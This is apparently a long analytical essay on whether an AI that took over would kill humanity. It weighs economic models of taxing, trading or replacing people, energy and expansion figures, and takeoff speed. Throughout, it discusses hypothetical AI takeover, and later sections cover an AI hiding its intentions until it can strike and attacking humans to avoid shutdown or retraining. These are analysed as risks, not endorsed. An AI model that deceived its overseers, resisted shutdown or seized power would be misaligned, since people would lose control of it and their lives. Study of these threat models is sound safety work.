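
Not all the dangers on this list lead to extinction. A war or a campaign of threats could kill billions and then stop, because winning doesn't require killing everyone. An AI trying to turn the whole planet into a data centre would have no such reason to stop. Christiano's 50% is for billions of deaths, so his figure for extinction can't be higher and is presumably lower. In the subtitle of the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says he expects large fractions of people to die but thinks literal extinction is unlikely.

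### Soares and Shulman

Soares replied to Christiano that he didn't think about this much either, but he disagreed about conflict. He doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain an advantage big enough to end them quickly. If he is right, the top danger on Christiano's list is smaller. But that doesn't obviously help the case for near-certain death, which would then depend even more on the AI not caring about humans.

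Soares used Christiano's own example of environmentalism to explain why he expected an AI that cared slightly about humans to replace them with an imitation. Humans who decided to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals or change nature to suit their own tastes, and an AI might make similar changes to humanity while preserving it. Soares also said that ECL had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely.

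Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years, then said he agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full". He also thought it mattered for honesty whether people would be killed, since most people care more about that than about who controls the distant future.

Soares called the discussion off-topic, described the proposed reasons for survival as "galaxy-brained", and added the note limiting his post to truly indifferent AIs. Shulman replied that even the narrower claim was incomplete, because an AI with no fondness for people might keep some alive for their usefulness in trade or science, or because it was uncertain how other powerful beings would respond if it killed them. Such reasons can be very weak and still be enough if keeping people alive takes almost no resources.

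Shulman also addressed the claim that killing people would be easier than watching them. He thought an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human and have them run the humans' habitat too, without using a large amount of resources compared with feeding the humans. The police would be more copies of machines the AI society already had everywhere.

Soares and Shulman could both be right. Killing everyone may well be easier than guarding them, even if guarding them would take very few resources. In that case, an AI with no reason at all to keep people alive would kill them however small the saving, while an AI with even a weak reason to spare them would weigh that reason against the size of the saving.

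They also differed over what survival would look like. Soares pictured humans confined to the solar system and permanently held at a low level of technology, and considered this outcome unlikely. Shulman pictured humanity getting a small share of the resources, which wouldn't necessarily mean either restriction.

### Where the two views agree

Christiano and Soares both think an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people. Neither expects people to survive by fighting back against a superintelligence, so anyone who survived would need the AI to have some reason to let them live.

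Soares also believed Christiano had accepted, as Greenblatt does, that a purely indifferent AI would kill people. Shulman's point about trade and science qualifies this claim a little. RomanS goes further and suggests that even an indifferent AI might leave people alone. The commenters weakened this part of the sceptical case the most, but Christiano's argument doesn't depend on it.

Christiano and Soares don't think much depends on the exact probability of death. Christiano considers the chance of billions dying unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. He also cares a lot about whether humanity goes on to build a flourishing civilisation, which a takeover could prevent even if everyone lived. Soares says that whether a few humans survive somewhere matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

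## The case that self-interest would restrain the AI

Christiano's argument depends on the AI caring about people at least slightly. Some economists, lawyers and philosophers think people might survive even if it gave human welfare no weight. The AI would still want resources, and it might get more of them by leaving people alive than by killing them. That could give even the "truly indifferent" AI of Soares's post a reason not to kill everyone.

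### A paperclip maker that needs zinc

The most detailed version of this argument comes from Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines a superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson then removes humanity's protections one at a time, and at each step he applies a theory that economists use to explain why the strong don't always take everything from the weak.

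At first, humans can still punish theft, for example by fining the AI or cutting off its electricity or internet access. They will do this only if punishing the AI leaves them better off than tolerating the theft. The AI foresees what they will do, so it buys the zinc if it expects to be punished and steals it otherwise.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals, each dominant in its own area. Humans can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. An AI that takes everything drives its producers away, so it may do better by *skimming*, or taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if the rival would take less, and he assumes that it would, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. Only the first reason works if the AIs are indifferent to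 people.

Thompson then considers a case without rivals, in which a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. He applies the economist Mancur Olson's theory of autocrats, in which a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its output, because a poorer population has less to take. The AI therefore taxes people but leaves them just enough to give them a reason to keep making zinc.

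In the bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. It would gain nothing from restraint. Humans can respond by making only the zinc they need themselves. That leaves nothing worth stealing, so an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Suppose that ignoring the humans is worth 20 to the AI and that the zinc it could buy is worth 40. It will pay as long as it values zinc that arrives later at least half as much as zinc it has now. Otherwise it ignores the humans, who live at subsistence.

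### Taxing or stealing

After a takeover by a single AI, nobody can punish it and there is nowhere to flee, so the tax case matters most. It uses four quantities:

- *S* is what the AI gets in the first period if it steals everything.
- *T* is what it gets in every period if it taxes.
- *s* is what it gets in each later period after stealing, when people have little reason to produce much.
- δ is the AI's *discount factor*, the value it puts today on one unit of gain in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient AI has a δ close to 1.

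Thompson assumes that *S* is larger than *T*, and *T* larger than *s*. Taxing forever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1−δ). Stealing is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period, or *S* + δ*s*/(1−δ). The AI prefers to tax when

*T*/(1−δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and rearranging gives

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left-hand side is the discounted loss of output that stealing would cause, and the right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by taxing.

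Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if δ is at least two-thirds. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190, but if δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110. The same inequality applies when there are rivals, but *T* is then the income from skimming and *s* is what remains after people have fled.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because a digital mind can have backups and no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. He therefore warns against proposals to make AIs safer by giving them short-term preferences, which he thinks would encourage a powerful AI to steal. A patient AI might even commit itself to a fixed tax schedule, so that people would invest more and it could tax a larger output. But even an AI with a long potential life would have good reason to take what it could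 now if it expected a rival to overthrow it next year.

He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: humans cannot credibly punish the AI, they have no exit, and the AI is short-sighted. But an AI takeover almost guarantees that humans cannot punish the AI, and if a single AI has taken over, they have no exit either. Avoiding the worst outcome then depends entirely on the AI being patient.

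The worst outcome in this model also leaves some people alive, because an AI that steals everything still collects *s* in every later period from the people who produce it. Thompson shows when an AI would rather tax people than rob them, but the model does not give the AI the option of doing without people altogether.

### Getting rich without a war

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that AIs with strange goals would usually do better by growing rich within the law than by overthrowing it. A takeover attempt might fail, and even planning one is risky, because any ally the AI recruits could expose it. If AIs are as capable as pessimists expect, they could sell their work and soon own far more than humans do. Humans would then pose no threat and have comparatively little worth stealing.

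Barnett adds that AIs would need secure property among themselves. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. AIs might have a similar reason to respect human property, since newer models will make them obsolete too. But younger people hope to reach 80 themselves, while no AI will turn into a human, so AIs could agree on rules that protected obsolete AIs and left humans out.

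Another objection is that war is expensive today because people are valuable. The online essay *AGI and war* makes this argument in reply to the economist Garett Jones, who had pointed out that the powerful now generally trade with the powerless instead of destroying them. Most of the value of production now goes to human workers, so killing people destroys the most valuable thing there is to win, but AGI would change that.

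In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that under current law, humans and misaligned AIs would have strong reasons to attack each other. A company that owns a misaligned AI will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the state will back the company. The AI can foresee this. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would do better in peace.

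A treaty not to fight wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that they can make ordinary deals with people, such as trading a new vaccine for computing power. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each side's total exceeds the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

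They leave discounting out of this calculation and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But if the AI discounts too heavily, no number of deals is enough. With a discount factor of δ per deal, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that made millions of deals a day would hardly discount at all between one and the next, so trade could still be worth more than attacking. But that depends on how much trade there is compared with what an attack would bring, which can't be determined from their invented numbers.

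Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from war, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by holding back alone. Each side has to trust that the other means to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help build that trust, and cite evidence that commerce reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less Hindu-Muslim conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely than others to vote for peace. But the main worry about AIs is that they could replace humans with cheaper workers, and no group in these examples could have done that to the other.

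These arguments bear more on whether an AI would try to take over than on what it would do afterwards. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that the classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on takeover being very easy. If it is hard, an AI has more to weigh up, and Barnett's lawful route to wealth looks better. Once an AI has taken over, though, avoiding the losses of a war is no longer a reason for restraint. Salib and Goldstein limit their case to AIs of "moderate power", meaning those with abilities within a wide margin of human level. They accept that there would be no basis for cooperation with an AI that could defeat humanity with trivial losses and had no use for human labour, but they think an AI could become far more capable than people before reaching that point.

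### Hot dogs, buns and horses

A superintelligence could gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything. The usual argument for this is *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at every task. Yudkowsky illustrates it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

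| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. So it makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. The trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

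The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky points out that it assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. Besides trading with Sylvania or ignoring it, Freedonia could take its land. If that land could support Freedonian workers for the 50 hours that Sylvanians now work, Freedonia would gain 50 hours of its own more productive labour, minus the cost of the conquest. By trading, it gains one hour. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could profit from trade with Native Americans but did not necessarily find their labour more profitable than the land they lived on.

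*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example using energy instead of hours. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20, and the person gets two hamburgers for half the usual energy. Both gain, but the AI saves only 10 joules. With the 10,000 joules the person used, it could have made 500 videos.

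Horses were once in the person's position. In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, a paper on what AI might do to people, the historian Matthew Lowenstein of the Hoover Institution traces horses' 6,000 years of work for humans. He explains that railways, which some people in the nineteenth century feared would make horses redundant, at first increased the demand for them, because the growing number of passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked at over 25 million around 1920. By then machines were starting to do almost everything a horse could do, and the number eventually fell to about 3 million. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the land it took to feed them. The history also suggests that a long period in which AI makes people richer would be little evidence of what happens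 later.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* disputes part of this account. The theory of comparative advantage applies only when each party owns itself and can choose to be left alone, and it implies only that neither will be worse off than it would have been on its own. Horses never had that choice, so the theory never applied to them. A conqueror who can force people to work doesn't have to pay them. The essay's conclusion about superintelligence is still close to Yudkowsky's, but forced labour is also roughly what Thompson means by taxation, and people might survive it if their work were worth more than their upkeep.

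Maxwell Tabarrok is more hopeful. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, he argues that humans are unlikely to share the fate of horses because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and so can specialise and trade with them. But he agrees that comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have work, not that they will earn enough to eat. In *What about the horses*, he reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Barnett think human labour may end up worth less than the cost of subsistence, which is a significant concession from Barnett. If they are right, people would have to live on their property and depend on the AIs continuing to respect it.

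### The option missing from Thompson's model

Thompson's AI can trade, tax or steal, but it cannot clear people away and give their land, energy and materials to its own machines. The horse objection amounts to adding that option. Taxing may well get the AI more than stealing, but it will not settle for *T* if it can get more from the same resources without people.

Suppose that replacing people has a one-off cost *K* and then brings in *R* in every period. Replacement beats taxing when *R*/(1−δ) − *K* is greater than *T*/(1−δ), or

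*R* − *T* > (1−δ)*K*.

Keep the earlier numbers and add an *R* of 60 and a *K* of 200, both invented. The three options are then worth the following amounts to the AI:

| Discount factor δ | Tax | Steal | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −80 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 5,800 |

In Thompson's model, patience protects humanity because an impatient AI steals from people while a patient one taxes them, and he expects a superintelligence to be very patient. But if the AI can also replace people, great patience becomes dangerous. If *R* is even slightly larger than *T*, a sufficiently patient AI will eventually recover the cost of replacing everyone, whereas a fairly patient one would still tax them. His warning about short-term preferences could then be backwards, since an AI with a shorter horizon might never find replacement worthwhile.

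In a footnote, Thompson addresses whether *R* is larger than *T*. He says that even if the AI were better than humans at making zinc, its processing power might be worth much more in interstellar engineering or the design of tiny machines. Making zinc would then have a high *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative given up, so the AI would gain more by leaving the zinc to people.

This would be a good answer if the AI had a fixed amount of processing power and had to use it for every job. But making zinc doesn't take a superintelligence, so the AI could design simple mining robots once and then build as many as it wanted. A comment on *What about the horses* makes the general point that economists usually treat the number of workers as fixed, which is reasonable for humans in the short term but misleading for engines and AIs. In the long run, the opportunity cost that matters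 is that of the land, energy and materials people use, which Thompson's footnote omits.

Salib and Goldstein argue, more carefully, that people keep a comparative advantage only if the AI is short of something that human workers don't use up. If it is short of computer chips, it should hire people for any job that would otherwise occupy chips, and pay them in food or medicine. If it is short of energy, it will want the energy that keeps people alive, and will let them "starve in the dark". They suggest that a powerful AI might escape an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But it could also escape a chip shortage by building more chip factories, which would need land and energy. A chip shortage could keep people employed for years, but it's hard to see why it would last forever.

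Producing something the AI wants is also not enough if the AI can get it more easily elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares trading with a superintelligence to getting $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault for a cookie. Arnault might value the cookie at more than $77, but he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. The same problem affects Thompson's suggestion that people could avoid theft by producing only for themselves, because refusing to make zinc is a serious threat only if the AI has no easier way to get zinc.

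Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect of its projects. He also thinks people could pay it to do less harm, and argues that they would want to pay more if the harm were greater. But they could pay only if they owned something that the AI valued and could not simply take.

### How good a deal could people get?

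If the AI would lose so much by killing everyone that it preferred a deal, the terms would depend on what it could get by fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would therefore get 40% on average by fighting and should accept any deal that gives it more, so humans could keep up to 60%.

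If the AI were 99% sure to win and a war would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect to end up with about 98% of them by fighting. Humans could therefore keep at most about 2%, and they might have to settle for 1%. A small share of a much richer world could be plenty, but at first it might not be enough to live on. At the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would take up about 4% of the world's land, and growing their food would take much more.

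Any deal would also have to last, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines why it might not. Bargains tend to break down when the two sides disagree about who would win, and AI capabilities are hard to measure. They also break down when one side is quickly getting stronger, because it cannot credibly promise to keep to the same terms once it could demand better ones. Goldstein expects AIs to keep gaining power, sometimes in sudden jumps. Humans who agreed to a 60% share this year might keep 2% at most a few years later.

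People do worse at each step of Thompson's argument, and he accepts that his tax-collecting AI could just as well be a slave-owner. He expects a patient AI to provide healthcare, food and education to the extent that they increased output. Such an AI would have no reason to keep eight billion people alive if a few million produced nearly as much. Billions could then die without humanity going extinct, since a few thousand people whose work was worth more than their upkeep would be enough for it to survive.

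## What an AI would gain from humanity's atoms, sunlight and time

An AI that could do without human workers would still gain by taking the matter and energy that people use, as Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms implies. But human bodies are worth almost nothing as material, and even Earth is worth little to an AI that can leave it. Such an AI would mainly gain time by not sparing people.

### Bodies and the biosphere

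Eight billion people weighing 50 kilograms on average weigh 400 million tonnes in total. Spread evenly over the Earth's surface, that is less than a gram per square metre, the same as a layer of rock about 0.3 micrometres thick. If the Earth's crust averages about 20 kilometres thick, its mass is roughly 70 billion times that of all human bodies. Rock is a poor source of the carbon and water in a body, but the air and the oceans hold far more of both than people do.

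Soares puts more weight on energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day, though he warns that he hasn't done the calculation for years.

The calculation is easy to redo roughly. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the sunlight that Earth intercepts at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 1.7 × 10²² joules a day. A common round figure for the dry mass of all living things is a trillion tonnes. If each kilogram releases 18 million joules when burned, roughly as wood does, the biosphere holds about 1.8 × 10²² joules, which is about one day of sunlight rather than ten.

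Soares's figure is about right if "collecting" means using ordinary solar panels. Clouds and air block about half the incoming sunlight, and a typical panel turns about a fifth of the rest into electricity, so it captures only about a tenth of the total energy. A superintelligence would presumably have better panels, or put them in space.

Either way, the biosphere's energy is tiny compared with what the Sun gives off. At Ord's figure of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the Sun takes about 45 millionths of a second to emit as much energy as the biosphere holds. If the biosphere holds ten times as much, as in Soares's figure, the Sun still takes less than half a thousandth of a second. The AI could also burn the biosphere only once, while the Sun will keep shining for billions of years.

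Soares answers that energy available early could be worth more than the same energy later. It might speed up the AI's thinking, engineering or space probes, and so let it reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in a podcast interview, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, saying that using up the energy on Earth's surface would let an AI colonise the universe "slightly earlier". How much that is worth depends on how quickly galaxies move out of range.

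### Sunlight and Bernard Arnault's $77

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* is Yudkowsky's answer to people who think the size of the solar system would protect Earth. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and considers leaving a gap so that light can reach the planet.

An AI that could capture all of the Sun's energy would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. This share is the area of Earth's disc, which has a radius of 6.4 million metres, divided by the area of a sphere with a radius of 150 billion metres, Earth's distance from the Sun. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky expects that Arnault would refuse to give someone that amount.

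The comparison is meant to show that even a small loss needs a reason. An AI that leaves the gap has slightly less energy for everything else it wants, and it has no reason to accept that loss for Earth's sake unless it cares about something that lives there. Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money before he reached three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that.

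Commenters objected that the real Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times $77, so it would have been right to expect a man that rich to spare a little for the less fortunate. Another thought the example unfair because people would be asking only to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a random wish.

These objections don't refute the narrow point, since Arnault gives to causes he wants to support. But they do show that the example is little evidence of what an AI would want. Yudkowsky assumes that the AI has no interest in people and then shows that it wouldn't spare them just because doing so would take few of its resources. He says himself that his argument depends almost entirely on "if he wanted to" and very little on the $170 billion. No calculation about sunlight can settle whether an AI would want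 to spare people.

Yudkowsky also points out that an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or four millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. This assumes that the AI has an efficient way to make food, because crops capture only a small part of the light that reaches them. But even the total power use of present civilisation, which Ord puts at 12 trillion watts, is a tiny part of the sunlight reaching the planet.

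The $77 figure also applies only to an AI that has a single star. Ord estimates that a civilisation travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. For an AI that had spread to even a thousand of them, Earth's sunlight would be equivalent to less than eight cents of Arnault's fortune.

### Why industry is the likelier killer

Harvesting people for their atoms would take an AI deliberate effort and gain it very little. However, its factories could kill people as a side effect. MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without thinking about it.

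The factories would probably start on Earth because the mines, power stations and machines are already here. People mine Australia even though the asteroid belt holds far more metal. Working in space would be easier for an AI than for people, but so would mining Australia.

Heat is the hardest by-product to avoid, because nearly all the energy a factory or computer uses ends up as heat. A planet radiates heat into space in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so we can estimate how much a given amount of waste heat would eventually warm the Earth. The table starts from Ord's figure for humanity's present power use. It assumes that the planet reflects 30% of the sunlight it receives, and it ignores melting ice, extra water vapour and other feedbacks.

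| Power used on Earth (watts) | Doublings from today | Eventual warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion | 0 | negligible |
| 2,000 trillion | about 7 | about 1 °C |
| 20,000 trillion | about 11 | about 10 °C |
| 200,000 trillion | about 14 | about 70 °C |

Power use would have to double only six or seven times to take the planet from slightly warmer to too hot for people to live on. If the AI's industry doubled every week, it could grow from today's power use to the level in the table's last row in 14 weeks, which roughly fits MIRI's claim that Earth could become uninhabitable within a few months. If it doubled every year, the same growth would take 14 years. The oceans would take a long time to warm, so the full effect would come later than the table implies.

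The heat problem arises mainly if the AI gets its power from something like fusion, or beams it down from space. Collecting sunlight that was going to fall on Earth anyway would add much less heat, but the solar panels would cover the ground, and people would lose their farmland instead. There would also be chemical pollution. Machines don't need to breathe the air or drink the water, so an AI indifferent to people would have little reason to keep either clean.

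Losing the Sun would be just as deadly, but it would probably come later, because the AI would first need enough industry to build the collectors. Soares expects Earth to freeze once the collectors surround the Sun. Yudkowsky instead describes the sunlight as "transformed to infrared". Collectors can't hold heat forever, so a shell of them inside Earth's orbit would re-emit most of the Sun's energy as infrared. Earth might then stay fairly warm, but plants can't grow by infrared light, so everyone who depended on them would starve.

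An AI could avoid all this. Based on the table, it could increase power use on Earth more than 150-fold while warming the planet by only about 1 °C. It could then use that power to move its growth into space before heat became a serious problem. This would delay its expansion somewhat compared with ignoring the damage. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

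### What a month's delay loses

A month's delay matters to an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible, because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Distant galaxies are receding so quickly that nothing leaving Earth now, even at the speed of light, could ever reach them. Ord calculates that the limit of what can be reached is currently 16.5 billion light years away and gets about one light year closer each year.

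The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so a small fractional cut in the radius reduces the volume by about three times that fraction. Three divided by 16.5 billion is about one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. At that rate, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe, and a day's delay about one part in 1.8 trillion.

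In absolute terms, these losses are enormous. About three galaxies pass out of reach every year, and thousands of stars every second, so Soares is right that a faster start could mean extra galaxies. But about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. In *The precipice*, his book about existential risk, Ord (2020) concludes that the expansion doesn't call for a desperate rush into space, because the share of galaxies lost matters, not the number. In the later paper, he says that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or made a successful launch more likely by the same amount.

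Ord has human civilisation in mind, but the same test applies to an AI. It might well wait a few months to improve its probes, and if it could do that without wrecking the Earth, sparing people in the meantime would hardly delay it.

The proportions stay almost the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster. An AI with slower spacecraft can reach fewer galaxies, but it also loses fewer by waiting. The calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating roughly as cosmologists expect. If it doesn't, Ord's limits might not apply and the loss from delay would need recalculating.

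Delay also wastes the light that stars give off in the meantime. Ord thinks this loss could be insignificant, because stars give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light and there may be much better ways to get energy from matter. Matter dropped into a black hole, for example, gives off 5.7% of its mass as light.

The calculation supports Christiano's guess that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. At Ord's rate, the AI would lose a trillionth by waiting a little under two days and a billionth by waiting five years. The month that Christiano thought most likely falls well inside that range. Burning the biosphere looks even less important. If it gave the AI a one-day head start, it would increase the AI's resources by about half a trillionth.

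On the same scale as Arnault's $77, the amounts look like this.

| What the AI gives up | Share | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 in 10 billion of the Sun's output | $77 |
| 800 gigawatts for human bodies | 2 in a million billion of the Sun's output | 0.03 cents |
| A year's delay | 1 in 5 billion of the reachable universe | $34 |
| A month's delay | 1 in 60 billion of the reachable universe | $2.80 |
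| A day's delay | 1 in 1.8 trillion of the reachable universe | 9 cents |

An indifferent AI wouldn't pay even the 0.03 cents, but for any other AI a very weak reason to spare people could be enough.

### Saving the planet, the people or only their minds

An AI could keep people alive with fewer resources than it would take to preserve the Earth. Greenblatt compares three options. Preserving the planet, in the sense of avoiding catastrophic environmental damage, would take the most, though he thinks it would probably still be less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Sheltering people while the AI boiled the oceans would take less. Scanning people's brains and running the minds on computers would take the least, which he guesses might be about a trillionth, or possibly even less. If the AI's resources were Arnault's fortune, a billionth would be $170 and a trillionth would be 17 cents.

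So an AI that only very slightly wanted people to survive might well choose one of the options that use fewer resources. It would, in a sense, be taking care of people, but they could still lose the entire natural world and most of what they value about their lives.

Scanning people's minds and running the copies would take fewer resources than the other options, but it least clearly counts as survival. Greenblatt counts scanned people as dead unless they agreed to the scan or would be fine with it on reflection. Someone who thinks a copy of a mind is a different person would say that everyone had died, even those who agreed. Storing the scans without running them would take even fewer resources, but nobody would be alive in any ordinary sense unless the AI ran them later.

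An AI could also use fewer resources by keeping fewer people alive. At 100 watts each, 10,000 people need one megawatt, which is less than a large wind turbine can produce. Keeping that many alive would be enough to prevent extinction, but almost everyone would still die.

The shelter has to exist before people need it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI willing to spend a dollar on your survival. While the Earth is intact, air and food are already there. Once the AI is quickly taking the planet apart, they become expensive products, and a dollar won't buy a place in a space station. Whether such a weak preference saves people could therefore depend on how early the AI acts on it. An AI that planned ahead would presumably notice this, but it would still have to start on the shelter before its industry had done too much damage.

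### When a small cost becomes a large one

All these figures are based on the assumption that a galaxy in ten billion years is worth as much as one today. An AI with a discount rate above zero would value the later galaxy less. If it valued a gain 1% less for each year it had to wait, delaying everything by a month would reduce the value of what it hoped to get by about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the loss from the expansion of the universe.

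Most people would not call a 1% discount rate impatient, but even a far lower rate can put humans at risk. Greenblatt says that a very weak wish to keep humans alive could fail to protect them if a delay of around a month reduced the AI's gains by much more than one part in a million. At a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, a month's delay already reduces them by about one part in a million. An AI with that rate would value a gain 58,000 years away about half as much as the same gain today, yet it would still be too impatient for the most optimistic version of the argument.

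An AI that discounts the future would also have to give up a much larger share of what it cares about to leave Earth alone. Ord calculates that reaching half of the galaxies within range would take about 30 billion years, even at the speed of light. At any ordinary discount rate, these galaxies are worth practically nothing, so the AI would care only about what it could get fairly soon. Earth is a much larger part of that total than of everything within range.

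Patience therefore matters differently here than in the choice between taxing people and replacing them. A patient AI would still gain by replacing people, but the gain would be a tiny share of all it could hope to gain, so even a weak reason to spare them might outweigh it.

Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they won, and because they would be readier to accept a deal from humans that benefited them immediately. This is a good reply for an AI that cares mostly about the next few months, but not for one that looks 58,000 years ahead, which would lose almost nothing by spending a few years on a takeover. It is hard to say how likely such a discount rate is. A superintelligence need not have a rate of exactly zero, but there is also no obvious reason why training would produce one in this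 range.

Christiano fears conflict between AIs, which can have the same effect even on an AI with no discount rate. Suppose two equally large AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect people and the other doesn't, it ends up half the size of its rival and gets a third of the universe instead of half. Even a one-day pause would lower its share by more than half a percentage point, about ten billion times what it would lose from a day's delay if it had no rival.

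These numbers are invented, but the huge difference doesn't depend much on the details, and faster growth widens it. An AI that could double its industry in a day would need less time to move it off the planet, so with no rival it would give up less by sparing people. With a rival, it would lose a third of its share by pausing for a single day.

The AIs could avoid this by both agreeing to wait. If each paused for a month, neither would fall behind, and together they would lose only one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt therefore treats a race as dangerous to people only if the AIs can't coordinate. Each would need a way to check that the other wasn't secretly building, and an AI that cared nothing for people might demand something in return for waiting. Greenblatt also notes that rapid growth will happen even if only some of the AIs want it, unless the others reach an agreement with them or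 actively fight them.

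## Whether humans could switch the AI off, and whether they would stay a threat

An AI fighting a rival might kill people because it was in a hurry. It might also kill them because they could switch it off or build another superintelligence. RomanS thinks the off switch would matter only for milliseconds after an AI began to improve itself, and that people would be harmless to it after that. Whether that is right depends mostly on takeoff speed, and a slower takeoff is not safer in every respect.

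### How long the switch would work

A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a light. If people had only milliseconds, nobody could react in time, so RomanS's claim implies that people could never stop such an AI.

An AI could hardly improve in milliseconds if it had to run experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a better training method and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on an AI chip. A thousand chips would need three hours to do that much computing, and doing it in a millisecond would take about 11 billion chips. A superintelligence might learn more from each experiment, but it would have to learn enormously more to finish in milliseconds.

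The case for a very fast takeoff assumes that an AI could skip most of this by inspecting its own workings and writing a more efficient version. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* reasoned that the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann ran on about 20 watts, so a million minds as good as his could in principle run on about $1,000 of electricity an hour. This suggests that AI could become much more efficient, but it doesn't show how quickly an AI could achieve those gains.

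An AI could also become cleverer than people while still depending on them. A superintelligence that appeared overnight would need people to maintain the buildings that house its chips and to operate the power stations that supply them. Another commenter expected AGI to lead to superintelligence within six months, but thought that technology like nanotech might take a further year, or possibly just a month. People could still do the AI serious damage during some of that time, though they might lose their own electricity if they cut off its power.

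Humans would also have to realize that they should switch the AI off. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions until it can strike decisively, and if nobody suspects anything, having a year to act may be little better than having a millisecond. A slow takeoff could help because, as one commenter pointed out, the first AI to try to wipe out humanity might be too weak to succeed, which would warn people before a stronger one tried.

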